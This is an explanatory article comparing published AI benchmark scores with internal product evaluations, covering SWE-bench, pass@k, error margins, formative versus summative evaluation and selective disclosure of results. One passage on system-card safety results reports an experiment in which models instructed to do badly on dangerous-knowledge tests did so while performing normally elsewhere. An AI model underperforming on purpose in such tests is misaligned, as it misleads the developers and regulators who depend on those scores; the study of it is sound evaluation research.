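# Published AI Benchmark Scores and Product Evaluations: Why They Serve Different Purposes

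## What benchmarks, evaluations and headline scores are

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and grades what it does. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many people share so that they can compare systems. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted as its common way of comparing methods. A company can write an evaluation for its own use and keep the results private, but a benchmark is of little use if nobody else runs it. A headline score is a benchmark result that a company features in a release announcement or an advertisement.

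### Origins in computer purchasing

Benchmarks were first used in computing to decide which machine to buy. Lewis and Crews (1985), in *The Evolution of Benchmarking as a Computer Performance Evaluation Technique*, trace the practice to the early 1960s. Conti (1979), in *Findings of the Standard Benchmark Library Study Group*, writes that perhaps the earliest standard benchmarks on record were a set of problems from the Auerbach Corporation, which published reports comparing computer vendors. Auerbach coded common office jobs, such as updating a file, for each vendor's machine, but it calculated the running times from published instruction speeds instead of running the programs.

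The National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Benchmarking ADP Systems in the Competitive Procurement Environment* (1977) advised US federal agencies to assemble programs that represented their expected workload and watch them run on the vendor's proposed system. GAO's *Benchmarking* (1982), a report by Congress's auditors, found that this was the most common technique for choosing federal computer equipment. Benchmarking was expensive, so officials kept returning to the idea of a standard library of test programs that every agency could use. Conti's study group could not establish whether such a library was feasible, largely because there was no accepted definition of what made a standard program representative of a particular buyer's work. A 1971 study for the Air Force had already raised the concern that vendors' systems might end up tuned to the standard programs rather than the real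 workload.

Benchmarks have been used commercially for as long as they have existed. In *Benchmarking* (2002), Weicker, who wrote a widely used 1980s processor benchmark, called benchmarking "almost by definition, related to computer marketing" and observed that vendors' marketing departments mostly paid for it in the end. AI research adopted benchmarking in the 1980s, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a common test for speech-to-text systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits ImageNet, a later image-classification benchmark, with setting off the deep learning boom in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other entries.

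### From one task to a chart

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, is an example of how a modern score is produced. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also modified the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of each change and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

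One of them comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user had reported that Django's login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The programmers fixed this by adding a short check that stops the function early if the username or password is missing. An AI system attempting this task receives the user's report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own code change.

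The system never sees the tests that decide the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that these tests come in two sets. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is repaired. The other set already passes and must keep passing, so that a repair that breaks something else does not count as a success. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes, but the change need not resemble the one that the human programmers wrote.

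Most of the terms in this section come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Each try at a task is an attempt, which Anthropic calls a trial. Testers often make several attempts because AI systems vary from run to run. The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. In SWE-bench the grader is code, but for an essay or a customer conversation it may be a person or another AI model with a written list of criteria. Graders can also check different things. An agent (a system that takes actions with tools) can report at the end of a conversation that it has booked a flight, but it is better to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

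A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the commands it writes, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. In the first SWE-bench experiments, in 2023, the harness was simple. A search program picked out some files, the model wrote a patch in reply, and the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Later harnesses let a model explore the code, edit it, run it and try again.

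A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists the model Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% on one version of SWE-bench with a minimal harness and at 72.7% with its developer's own. The survey also cautions that reasoning settings and the number of permitted retries differ between sources, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that nearly all such comparisons test each pairing of model and harness only once, and that the direction of the effect varies from model to model. Even so, a score reported without its harness is incomplete, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that scores are usually published with only the model's name.

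The final score is the number of tasks the system resolved divided by the total, so 400 successes on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified become 80%. OpenAI selected this subset of SWE-bench with software engineers in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, related benchmark with 642 tasks, of which the best system resolves 99.4%. Its results table lists each system's model, reasoning effort setting, harness and margin of error. A chart with one bar per model would omit the last three.

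### The model and the product

Customers rarely use the bare model. A product adds standing instructions, tools and access to the customer's data, and it comes with a price and a speed. The difference was visible from the start of the commercial market for AI coding tools. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the research version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one try at each. They also stated that GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool that programmers could install, ran on "a distinct production version" of Codex.

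The usual percentage score does not include price or speed. On SWE-bench, a repair that took an hour and cost twenty dollars counts as much as one that took a minute and cost ten cents. Testers can still record both. Anthropic recommends tracking response time, cost per task and error rates on a fixed set of tasks, and a team that does so may well prefer the system with the lower pass rate.

Three parties have an interest in these numbers. The model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model. A second company may build a product on that model. Descript, for instance, offers an AI agent that helps people edit video, and the company tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. No public coding benchmark covers these criteria. The buyer pays for the product or for direct access to the model, and has particular work to get done.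 One firm can have more than one of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also sells Claude Code, a coding product that is also used as a harness in benchmark tables, including the one from Dan and colleagues.

### One attempt or several

The claim that a system "solved 80% of tasks" is incomplete without the number of attempts it had at each task. Researchers usually report the success rate on the first attempt, written pass@1. Two other measures are pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed.

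If a system succeeds at a task 75% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. The chance that it fails all three times is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%. The same system can therefore correctly score 42%, 75% or 98% on the same task, depending on whether the score measures success on all three attempts, on a single attempt, or on at least one of three.

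The right figure to use depends on what happens to failed attempts. Pass@k suits work where good answers can be sorted from bad, as a test suite does for code. Chen and colleagues, who popularized the measure, found that Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. But they pointed out that an autocomplete user has no test suite and wants to see one suggestion. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for customer service, because an agent handling the same request from thousands of people has to get it right each time. It tested agents in simulated retail and airline conversations. GPT-4o, a leading model that year, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

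Testers estimate both figures by running each task more than k times. Suppose a system succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a task, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of those combinations, so pass^3 for that task is about 29%. At least one run succeeded in 119 of them, so pass@3 is about 99%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

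Because of that averaging, nobody can work out pass^k for a whole benchmark from the headline percentage. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the open-weight model Devstral-2 ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table compares their results with values calculated as if every task were equally hard.

| | At least one success in 5 | First attempt | All 5 succeed |
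|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 63.5% chance | 99% | 63.5% | 10% |
| Measured by Bjarnason and colleagues | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |

The measured figures lie much closer together because tasks differ in difficulty. Devstral-2 solves many tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repetition changes little in either case. A company has to run tasks repeatedly to know how reliable its product is.

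### How much of a lead is noise

Even a first-attempt score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks, so that a different draw would have produced a somewhat different score. For tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the standard error of the pass rate is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 80% on 500 tasks the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, about 1.8 percentage points, and the margin is about 3.5 points. The score is compatible with anything from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. A company's private test of 50 tasks would, at the same pass rate, have a margin of 11 points.

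The margin on a lead is wider than the margin on a score, since both scores are uncertain. For two systems near 80% on 500 tasks, it is about 5 points if the reader has only the two percentages. A reader who has the task-by-task results can calculate a narrower margin. The same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so subtracting the results task by task cancels much of the luck in which tasks were selected. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the lead falls to 3.5 points, the same as for a single score, which is still wider than a three-point lead. Miller remarks that the industry usually prints the highest number in bold, without necessarily testing whether the difference is significant.

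Some of this uncertainty comes from the system rather than the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not eliminate the spread.

The simple formula can also understate the margin of error, because it assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench takes all of its tasks from 12 projects, so if a system tends to solve many of one project's tasks together, the real margin is larger. Miller gives the example of a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the proper standard error was three times the simple one. Near 100%, the formula can also place the top of the interval above a perfect score. Dan and colleagues use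 a variant, the Wilson interval, that cannot. Their two leading systems, built on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, score 99.4% and 99.1%, with intervals of 98.4 to 99.8 and 98.0 to 99.6. The two scores differ by about two tasks out of 642.

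## Two uses of a score, persuading outsiders and improving a product

A company can show its AI system's score to outsiders to persuade them to buy the system, invest in the company or write about it. Its staff can also use the score to decide what to change in the product and to check whether the last change made it worse. The same benchmark can serve either purpose, because the uses differ in which decision depends on the score. For example, a company might publish a coding benchmark score on a launch page to persuade outsiders, while its engineers run the same benchmark on two versions of a coding tool and keep the better one.

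Companies take benchmark scores seriously as a way to persuade outsiders. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, some of which describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing that helps attract customers and investors. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

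The two uses differ in more than their audience.

| | Persuading outsiders | Improving a product |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Customers, investors, the press, regulators | The people who build and run the product |
| Decision | Whether to buy, fund, write about or trust the system | What to change, keep or undo |
| Who pays for an error | Mostly the buyer and the people the system affects | At first the developer, and later the users if the fault ships |
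| After a bad result | The company can leave it out | The team looks for the cause |
| Useful life of the test | Until the leading systems all score about the same | As long as the product still has to do those tasks |
| Secrecy | Protects the tasks from training, but stops outsiders from checking the score | Mostly helps, but nobody outside can spot a faulty test |

A company can leave a poor score out of an announcement, which is one form of selective disclosure. Inside a team, a poor score is often more useful than a good one because it points to something that needs fixing.

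How long a test stays useful also depends on its purpose. A benchmark on which the leading systems score nearly perfectly, like the one Dan and colleagues describe, can no longer distinguish between them. But a product team may still want to run a test that its product passes every time. This is called a regression test, and it is worth running because a later change to the product may break something that already works.

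### Formative and summative evaluation

Education researchers drew a similar distinction in the 1960s. The United States had spent millions of dollars on new textbooks and teaching methods, and evaluators then compared students who used them with students on the old courses. *Evaluation In Instructional Design* (2012) recounts that many students on the new courses had learned very little, and that leading evaluators concluded someone should have found the problems sooner. One of them, Lee Cronbach, argued that evaluation does more good while a course is still in development than after it goes on sale. The philosopher Michael Scriven replied in a 1967 essay that named the two activities formative and summative evaluation, terms still in use.

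*Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), the German version of that essay, illustrates both with a new school curriculum. While the authors are still writing it, they may want to know whether it takes up too much teaching time, or whether pupils learn the difference between a prejudice and a political opinion. This is formative evaluation. Its results stay inside the institution developing the curriculum and help to improve it. Later, school officials have to decide whether the finished curriculum improves on the alternatives enough to justify its cost. The evaluation that helps them is summative, and its results go to people outside the institution.

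Scriven thought education needed both formative and summative evaluation. His counterexample to Cronbach was a set of primary school reading books from the late 1950s that were successful but racist. Only a negative summative evaluation got them out of the schools.

A headline score reaches much the same audience as a summative evaluation, but it comes from the seller. Scriven's summative evaluation is meant to help a school official decide well, even if that means rejecting the curriculum, whereas a company publishes a headline score hoping for a decision in its favor. Scriven also advised projects to keep their formative and summative evaluators separate where possible, because an evaluator who comes to identify with a project loses the independence needed for objective judgment. A developer that benchmarks its own model and announces the result has not made that separation.

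### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Koyejo applies the distinction to AI benchmarks. Koyejo begins with an argument that never seems to be settled. A policy researcher says that benchmark scores certify almost nothing about whether a system is fit for a real setting, and a machine-learning researcher answers that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both are right, because they have different uses in mind. The machine-learning researcher is defending the benchmark as a compass, which only has to show whether the work is going in the right direction, while the policy researcher is attacking it as a certificate, which has to justify trust in a finished system.

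He separates who acts on the score from whether they read it as a direction or a level, two things that people tend to confuse. This gives four combinations. The questions in the table are examples.

| | Read as a direction | Read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The builder acts | Did this week's change help? | Is the product good enough to launch? |
| An outsider acts | Which of these two models is ahead? | Is this system safe enough to allow? |

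Formative evaluation usually sits in the top-left cell and summative evaluation in the bottom-right. Koyejo's central claim is that errors come from what he calls migration, when someone takes a number produced for one cell and uses it for another without the evidence the new use requires.

Suppose a team tests two versions of a model on medical exam questions. The newer version scores 88% and the older one 84%. If the gap is larger than the noise, the team has some reason to keep the newer version. The team then announces the 88%, and a hospital takes it to mean that the model will answer 88% of patients' questions correctly. That conclusion requires evidence the team didn't need to choose between the versions, such as evidence that patients ask questions like those in exams and give the relevant facts as clearly as exam questions do.

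Koyejo adds that the two kinds of mistake harm different people. A team that misreads a score while improving its product loses a training cycle pursuing a gain that wasn't real. When a system passes a test it should have failed, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. He thinks regulators have the hardest job. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits. Regulators often have to either act after the harm or demand standardized evidence in advance, and companies will optimize for whatever standard the rule sets. Fields such as aviation and medical devices have certificates, but Koyejo says nobody yet has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

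Koyejo's claim that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal" conflicts with the older theory. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) lists the belief that formative evaluation can be less formal than summative evaluation among the errors that Scriven spent years correcting. Scriven's reason was that a careless evaluation during development sends the project in the wrong direction. The disagreement is partly about how easily a team can reverse a mistake. This is easy if the next test exposes the mistake, and hard if six months of work have followed from it. When a product is already in use, a change may reach customers within days, leaving little time for a more careful evaluation to catch what the rough one missed.

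Builders also need to know how good their product is, as well as whether it is improving. In *Formative, Preformative, and Proformative Evaluation*, Scriven discusses feedback to university teachers and distinguishes grading someone's work, or saying how good it is, from ranking it against other people's. He thought grading was generally more useful, even when the purpose was improvement. The same holds for a product. If an agent used to resolve 40% of customers' complaints and now resolves 50%, its builders still need to know that it fails half the time.

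### What practitioners do with scores

The best direct evidence on how people use benchmark scores at work comes from Hardy and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners over Zoom in September 2024. Koyejo was one of the researchers and relies on the study in his essay, so the study and the essay are not independent. The team first approached known experts, then found others through referrals, posts on LinkedIn and X, and professional networks. Eight participants worked in research, eight in or around products (including a nurse and a venture capitalist) and three in policy.

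People in research, product and policy all used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over what to do with a good result. Researchers counted a method as better if it scored better, and one team lead said that a paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. People in product and policy also wanted to know whether the better system was good enough.

In general, a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it accepted. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist on the product side said that when the numbers dropped, colleagues looked for the cause, which was sometimes a plain mistake, and occasionally worked late to try to get a better version in before a release. Any test covers only part of what a product has to do, so a clear failure on that part can be enough to reject the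 product, but a pass doesn't show that the rest works.

The evidence on launch decisions is more mixed. One software developer had never seen a benchmark determine whether a product launched. But the researchers marked ten interview passages in which a decision followed directly from a benchmark result, fourteen in which the result influenced a decision, and two in which it had no influence. These are counts of passages rather than people, but they suggest that the developer's experience was not universal.

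Hardy and colleagues also report that product and policy staff often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organization had built them for a specific task. The scientist with the late nights, who developed safety tests for his company, said he got "very nervous" when people called a model launchable on the strength of a benchmark, because nobody can know in advance how people will use a model. He wanted trials with test users as well. The chief technology officer of another company had given up on automated tests because the improvements that mattered were too subtle for them to detect, and relied on manual checks instead. However, most of the complaints quoted concern public benchmarks, so the finding about in-house tests has less support. The researchers also found that in-house tests closed part of the gap between testing and actual use.

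Participants were most satisfied with benchmarks that closely matched the product's task. Those who worked on speech recognition trusted their benchmarks because the score measures how many words are wrongly transcribed, which is also what users care about. One of them would still have liked native speakers to spend a couple of hours trying to break the model. The venture capitalist, by contrast, said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". If other investors agree, headline scores may persuade fewer people than companies hope.

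Nineteen people are too few to show how common these views are. All of them were in the United States, sixteen were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. They were also describing their own conduct, which people tend to make sound more careful than it was. Their views also date from 2024, when they were complaining about tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Today's models are far more capable, and many current benchmarks have an agent carry out a whole task, which makes the tests somewhat more like the job. But the scientist's worry about unpredictable users applies at least as much to an agent as to a model that answers exam questions.

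### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Koyejo's main evidence that a benchmark can give the wrong level but the right direction is an experiment with ImageNet, the image-classification benchmark. Researchers had been competing on the same test images for almost a decade, and their systems might have become good at those images in particular. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took new images from the same source, the photo site Flickr, and from a similar period. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed a given object, with instructions derived from the original ones. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the new test of 10,000 images.

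Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

According to this formula, a model 10 points ahead of another on the old test would be about 11 points ahead on the new one.

The slope of the line helps to explain the drop. Recht and colleagues divided the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

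drop = effect of tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + luck of the draw

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point at most. Tuning is unlikely to be the main cause, because the later models lost slightly less than the earlier ones, even though their developers had more years of results on the old images to learn from. The remaining explanation is difficulty, and a further experiment showed how easily it can shift. The researchers made three versions of the new test from the same pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how readily the workers had recognized the object. When an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. The choice of version therefore moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the gap between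 the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 winner) and a few models of similar accuracy.

A model's percentage on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy users should expect on other photographs, even ones from the same website. The ranking of models is much more reliable, but only when their scores aren't close. The model that came first on the old test came third on the new one, and the new leader had been fourth, but both scored 72.2% on the new test.

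Recht and colleagues say they cannot rule out that tuning raised every model's score by the same amount, which would have left the ranking unchanged. They also repeated the same task with the same kind of image, so the result does not show that a better ImageNet model would be better at, say, finding cracks in machine parts. Image classifiers in those years usually learned from one standard set of training images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include much more material that resembles a particular test than others do. Koyejo, who calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks", lists this among the things that can change a ranking.

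### Three harder cases

A developer that uses a public benchmark to guide its research is using the score internally, even though anyone can run the test. One doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks served as "sort of a vector" that showed whether the work was heading the right way. For this purpose, the benchmark only has to rank models correctly, and a mistake wastes some of the developer's effort. Using the same score to announce the finished work is a problem because the developer has chosen many of its steps for their effect on that score, so it is no longer an independent check on the result.

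A safety result in a system card is harder to classify. Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Suppose the card reports that the model gave almost no useful help with making a biological weapon. The developer may have relied on that result in deciding to release the model, and now also uses it to persuade regulators and the public to trust the model. Both the developer and these outsiders need to know how dangerous the model is in absolute terms, since it can be less dangerous than the previous one and still be too dangerous. The result therefore needs the same evidence as a certificate, whatever the company's motive for publishing it.

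That evidence is difficult to get. Eriksson and colleagues describe research which found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. Developers usually want high scores, but on tests of dangerous abilities a low score looks better, so they benefit if the test is too weak or the attempt to draw out what the model can do is halfhearted. In one 2024 experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The experiment shows that a low score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though it does not show that any company has hidden one this way. Scores can have legal as well as commercial consequences, because the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks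 a role in identifying general-purpose models that carry systemic risk.

An internal pass mark for launch is used to reach a verdict on a product, even though no outsider sees the score. Suppose a company will release a customer-service agent only if it handles at least 95% of 200 test conversations correctly. In Koyejo's scheme, the builder acts on this score but reads it as a level. Scriven's later definition of summative evaluation, quoted in *Evaluation In Instructional Design*, covers decision makers who need a verdict "for any reasons besides development". A manager who has to approve a launch fits that description, and a wrong verdict would hurt customers.

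The pass mark has to meet a higher standard than a comparison between two drafts. The test conversations have to resemble those customers will have. Even then, a score of 95% on 200 tasks has a margin of about 3 points either way, so the true rate could be 92%. The company also needs a reason for choosing 95%. An AI engineer gave Hardy and colleagues the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A firm might decide to wait for 95%, but if human lawyers score 60%, the models are already doing very well.

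Teams can also end up with a pass mark that nobody planned. Clinton and Hattie report Scriven's observation that a formative evaluation becomes summative by default when a budget decision is due and the decision maker has no other evidence. A product team is in the same position if it reaches its release date with only its development tests.

### Can one number serve both uses?

A reasonable objection is that a score is a measurement, and an accurate measurement is accurate for everyone. Clinton and Hattie lend this considerable support by arguing that no test is formative or summative in itself, and that only the interpretation differs. A Michelin inspector's opinion of a soup is summative for readers of the guide and formative for the chef. Hattie helped develop a national school testing system in New Zealand, and its developers resisted pressure from the government and teachers' groups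 to call it "formative assessment", because the same tests could serve both purposes. Scriven himself accepted that a well-run field trial of an unfinished curriculum could double as a summative evaluation of that early version.

One number can serve both uses, but each use needs its own supporting evidence, and showing how well a product performs usually takes more evidence than showing that it improved. Suppose a company tests its support agent on 300 past conversations, and the score rises from 82% to 88% after a change. The answer key may be wrong for some conversations, and the whole set may be easier than average. The same faults affect both scores, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. A buyer who reads the 88% as a success rate has no comparison to cancel the error, so wrong answers in the key and unusually easy conversations distort the figure, as do any differences between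 that company's customers and the buyer's.

The two uses also conflict in practice over how much of the test to reveal. An outsider can check a score only if the company reveals something about the tasks and how it ran them, but public tasks can end up in the training data of later models. The AI engineer with the legal example kept his company's test data private for this reason, and also made sure that its model providers would not retain or train on the data. A company that wants both benefits could publish some sample tasks and keep the rest hidden, or give the hidden tasks to an outside tester. Using an outside tester would also follow Scriven's advice about separate evaluators, since the people who built the product would not be the ones measuring it for buyers.

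## Which results companies choose to publish

A company can make a model look better than it is by running many tests and publishing only the good results, even if every published number is accurate. Outsiders seldom see the full list of tests a developer ran, so they can't tell how many results were left out. They can compare which results different developers publish.

### What 11 developers featured in 2025

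In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers featured when announcing new models in 2025. They selected the developers based on their standing on LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and on whether Stanford's yearly AI Index listed their models as notable. Seven were Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

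The researchers read the main announcement of each of 139 releases, usually a press release or company blog post, and recorded every benchmark by hand. They treated minor variants of a benchmark as the same one and, in their analysis, counted several sizes of one model as a single release. Only 112 of the 139 releases featured any benchmarks, and the full list came to 231 benchmarks.

Of those 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%. A buyer comparing two announcements may therefore find few benchmarks that appear in both.

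The 63.2% figure understates the overlap because it counts each benchmark once, however many developers featured it. Nearly three quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, also shared more benchmarks than other developers did. Of the benchmarks they featured for those models, 23.7% appeared in just one release.

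A benchmark may also appear only once for innocent reasons. The list includes tests of coding, translation, images, audio and video, and a developer announcing a video generator has no reason to report a mathematics score. About 28% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for some of that year's releases. Baack and colleagues recorded which benchmarks developers featured but not which ones they ran, so their data can't show how many of the missing scores were bad.

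Developers also gave the same benchmark different labels. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its creators describe as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes put it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes labelled it "text". Some of these labels are defensible, since programming takes reasoning. But a reader who sees a high reasoning score in one announcement and a high coding score in another may not realize that both came from the same problems.

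Much benchmark writing now happens in companies. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks that Western developers featured, 52.3% worked in industry. For benchmarks published in 2025, 64.5% worked in industry and 27.9% in academia. These are shares of authors, so a paper with fifty authors counts for more than one with five. Authors in industry do not necessarily work for the developer that features their benchmark, though developers wrote or co-wrote 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

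Baack and colleagues studied how developers advertise to the general public, so they deliberately left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release and resemble the system cards described earlier. This exclusion matters most for safety. None of the 231 benchmarks tests for bias or for resistance to malicious instructions, but developers usually put such results in model cards. The study therefore covers what companies advertise, which is less than they disclose altogether.

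### Why silence should give a bad result away

Economic theory suggests that companies would not benefit from withholding results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Buyers know that a seller with a good result would show it, so they take silence as a sign of a bad one. Sellers with middling results then have to publish too, or buyers will lump them in with the worst, and eventually almost every seller publishes.

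Suppose the quality of competing products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and can prove it for free, and buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If no seller published results, buyers would expect the average, 50, so any seller above 50 would do better by publishing. Once those sellers publish, buyers can work out that the products without published results lie between 0 and 50. They then expect 25 from those products, and the process repeats.

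| Quality buyers expect of a silent product | Sellers who now gain by publishing | Average quality of those still silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 to 50 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 | 3.125 |

The process can't stop at any quality above zero. If sellers withheld results for every product below some quality t, buyers would value those products at t/2, and a seller whose product was just below t could nearly double its price by publishing.

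This argument assumes that buyers know the seller has a result, that they can check what it publishes, that lying carries a penalty, and that everyone agrees on what counts as better. Selective disclosure would not be a concern in AI releases if these assumptions held.

### How well the argument fits AI releases

Small doubts about whether a result exists are enough to stop the process. Suppose that half of the sellers never ran the test, and that their products are as good on average as anyone else's. Out of 200 sellers, 100 have nothing to publish, and the average quality of their products is 50. Of the other 100, those below some quality t keep their results to themselves. That adds t silent sellers, with an average quality of t/2. Buyers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent product at

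(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t)

A seller at the cutoff must gain the same from publishing as from staying silent, so this value has to equal t. Solving for t gives about 41. Sellers with results below 41 stay silent, and buyers value their products at 41, although these products are worth only about 21 on average. Even if 90% of sellers have run the test, those with results below 24 can still stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers that haven't run it.

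Buyers of AI models can sometimes guess that an unpublished result exists. In July 2024 the safety researcher Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to announce Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. The theory predicts that buyers will make this inference, but the inference is only reliable for a benchmark that nearly every company reports. In the 2025 data, three quarters of announcements lacked the tenth most common benchmark, so its absence from any one of them was weak evidence of a bad score. Buyers can infer nothing when a company leaves out a private test they have never heard of, or results from other settings and versions of the model.

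Cost is a weak excuse for a large developer that leaves out a benchmark score. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) cites a cost of $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient setting. That is very little for a company that trains frontier models, so a missing score on a famous public benchmark should count against it more than against a small laboratory.

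The same costs matter more to anyone who wants to check a company's claims. One public comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000 for a single run, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite research finding that the cost of benchmarking frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. Checks do find discrepancies. In 2023, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, but outside researchers who gave it the same number of worked examples got 65.2%. Other differences in setup could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove Google's figure was wrong.

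Outsiders can also run a public benchmark that a developer left out, which limits how long the developer can hide a poor result. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues built their own benchmark of about a hundred everyday tasks partly for this reason, and a complete run costs less than $50. Their benchmark can't confirm a developer's scores on other benchmarks, but it gives buyers results that no developer selected.

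Developers seem to avoid outright lies. Chan, who works on model evaluations, judged that fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark performance were "almost always correct". This was one expert's opinion rather than a count, but it fits the theory's assumption that lying carries a penalty. A company can still be selective without lying. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with the GPT-4 scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both scores, so a reader who took the announcement to mean that Opus led OpenAI's newer model on most of them would have been wrong. Chan didn't think Anthropic's choice was unreasonable, because those were the figures OpenAI had published, and from his own use he believed that Opus was slightly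 better than GPT-4 Turbo.

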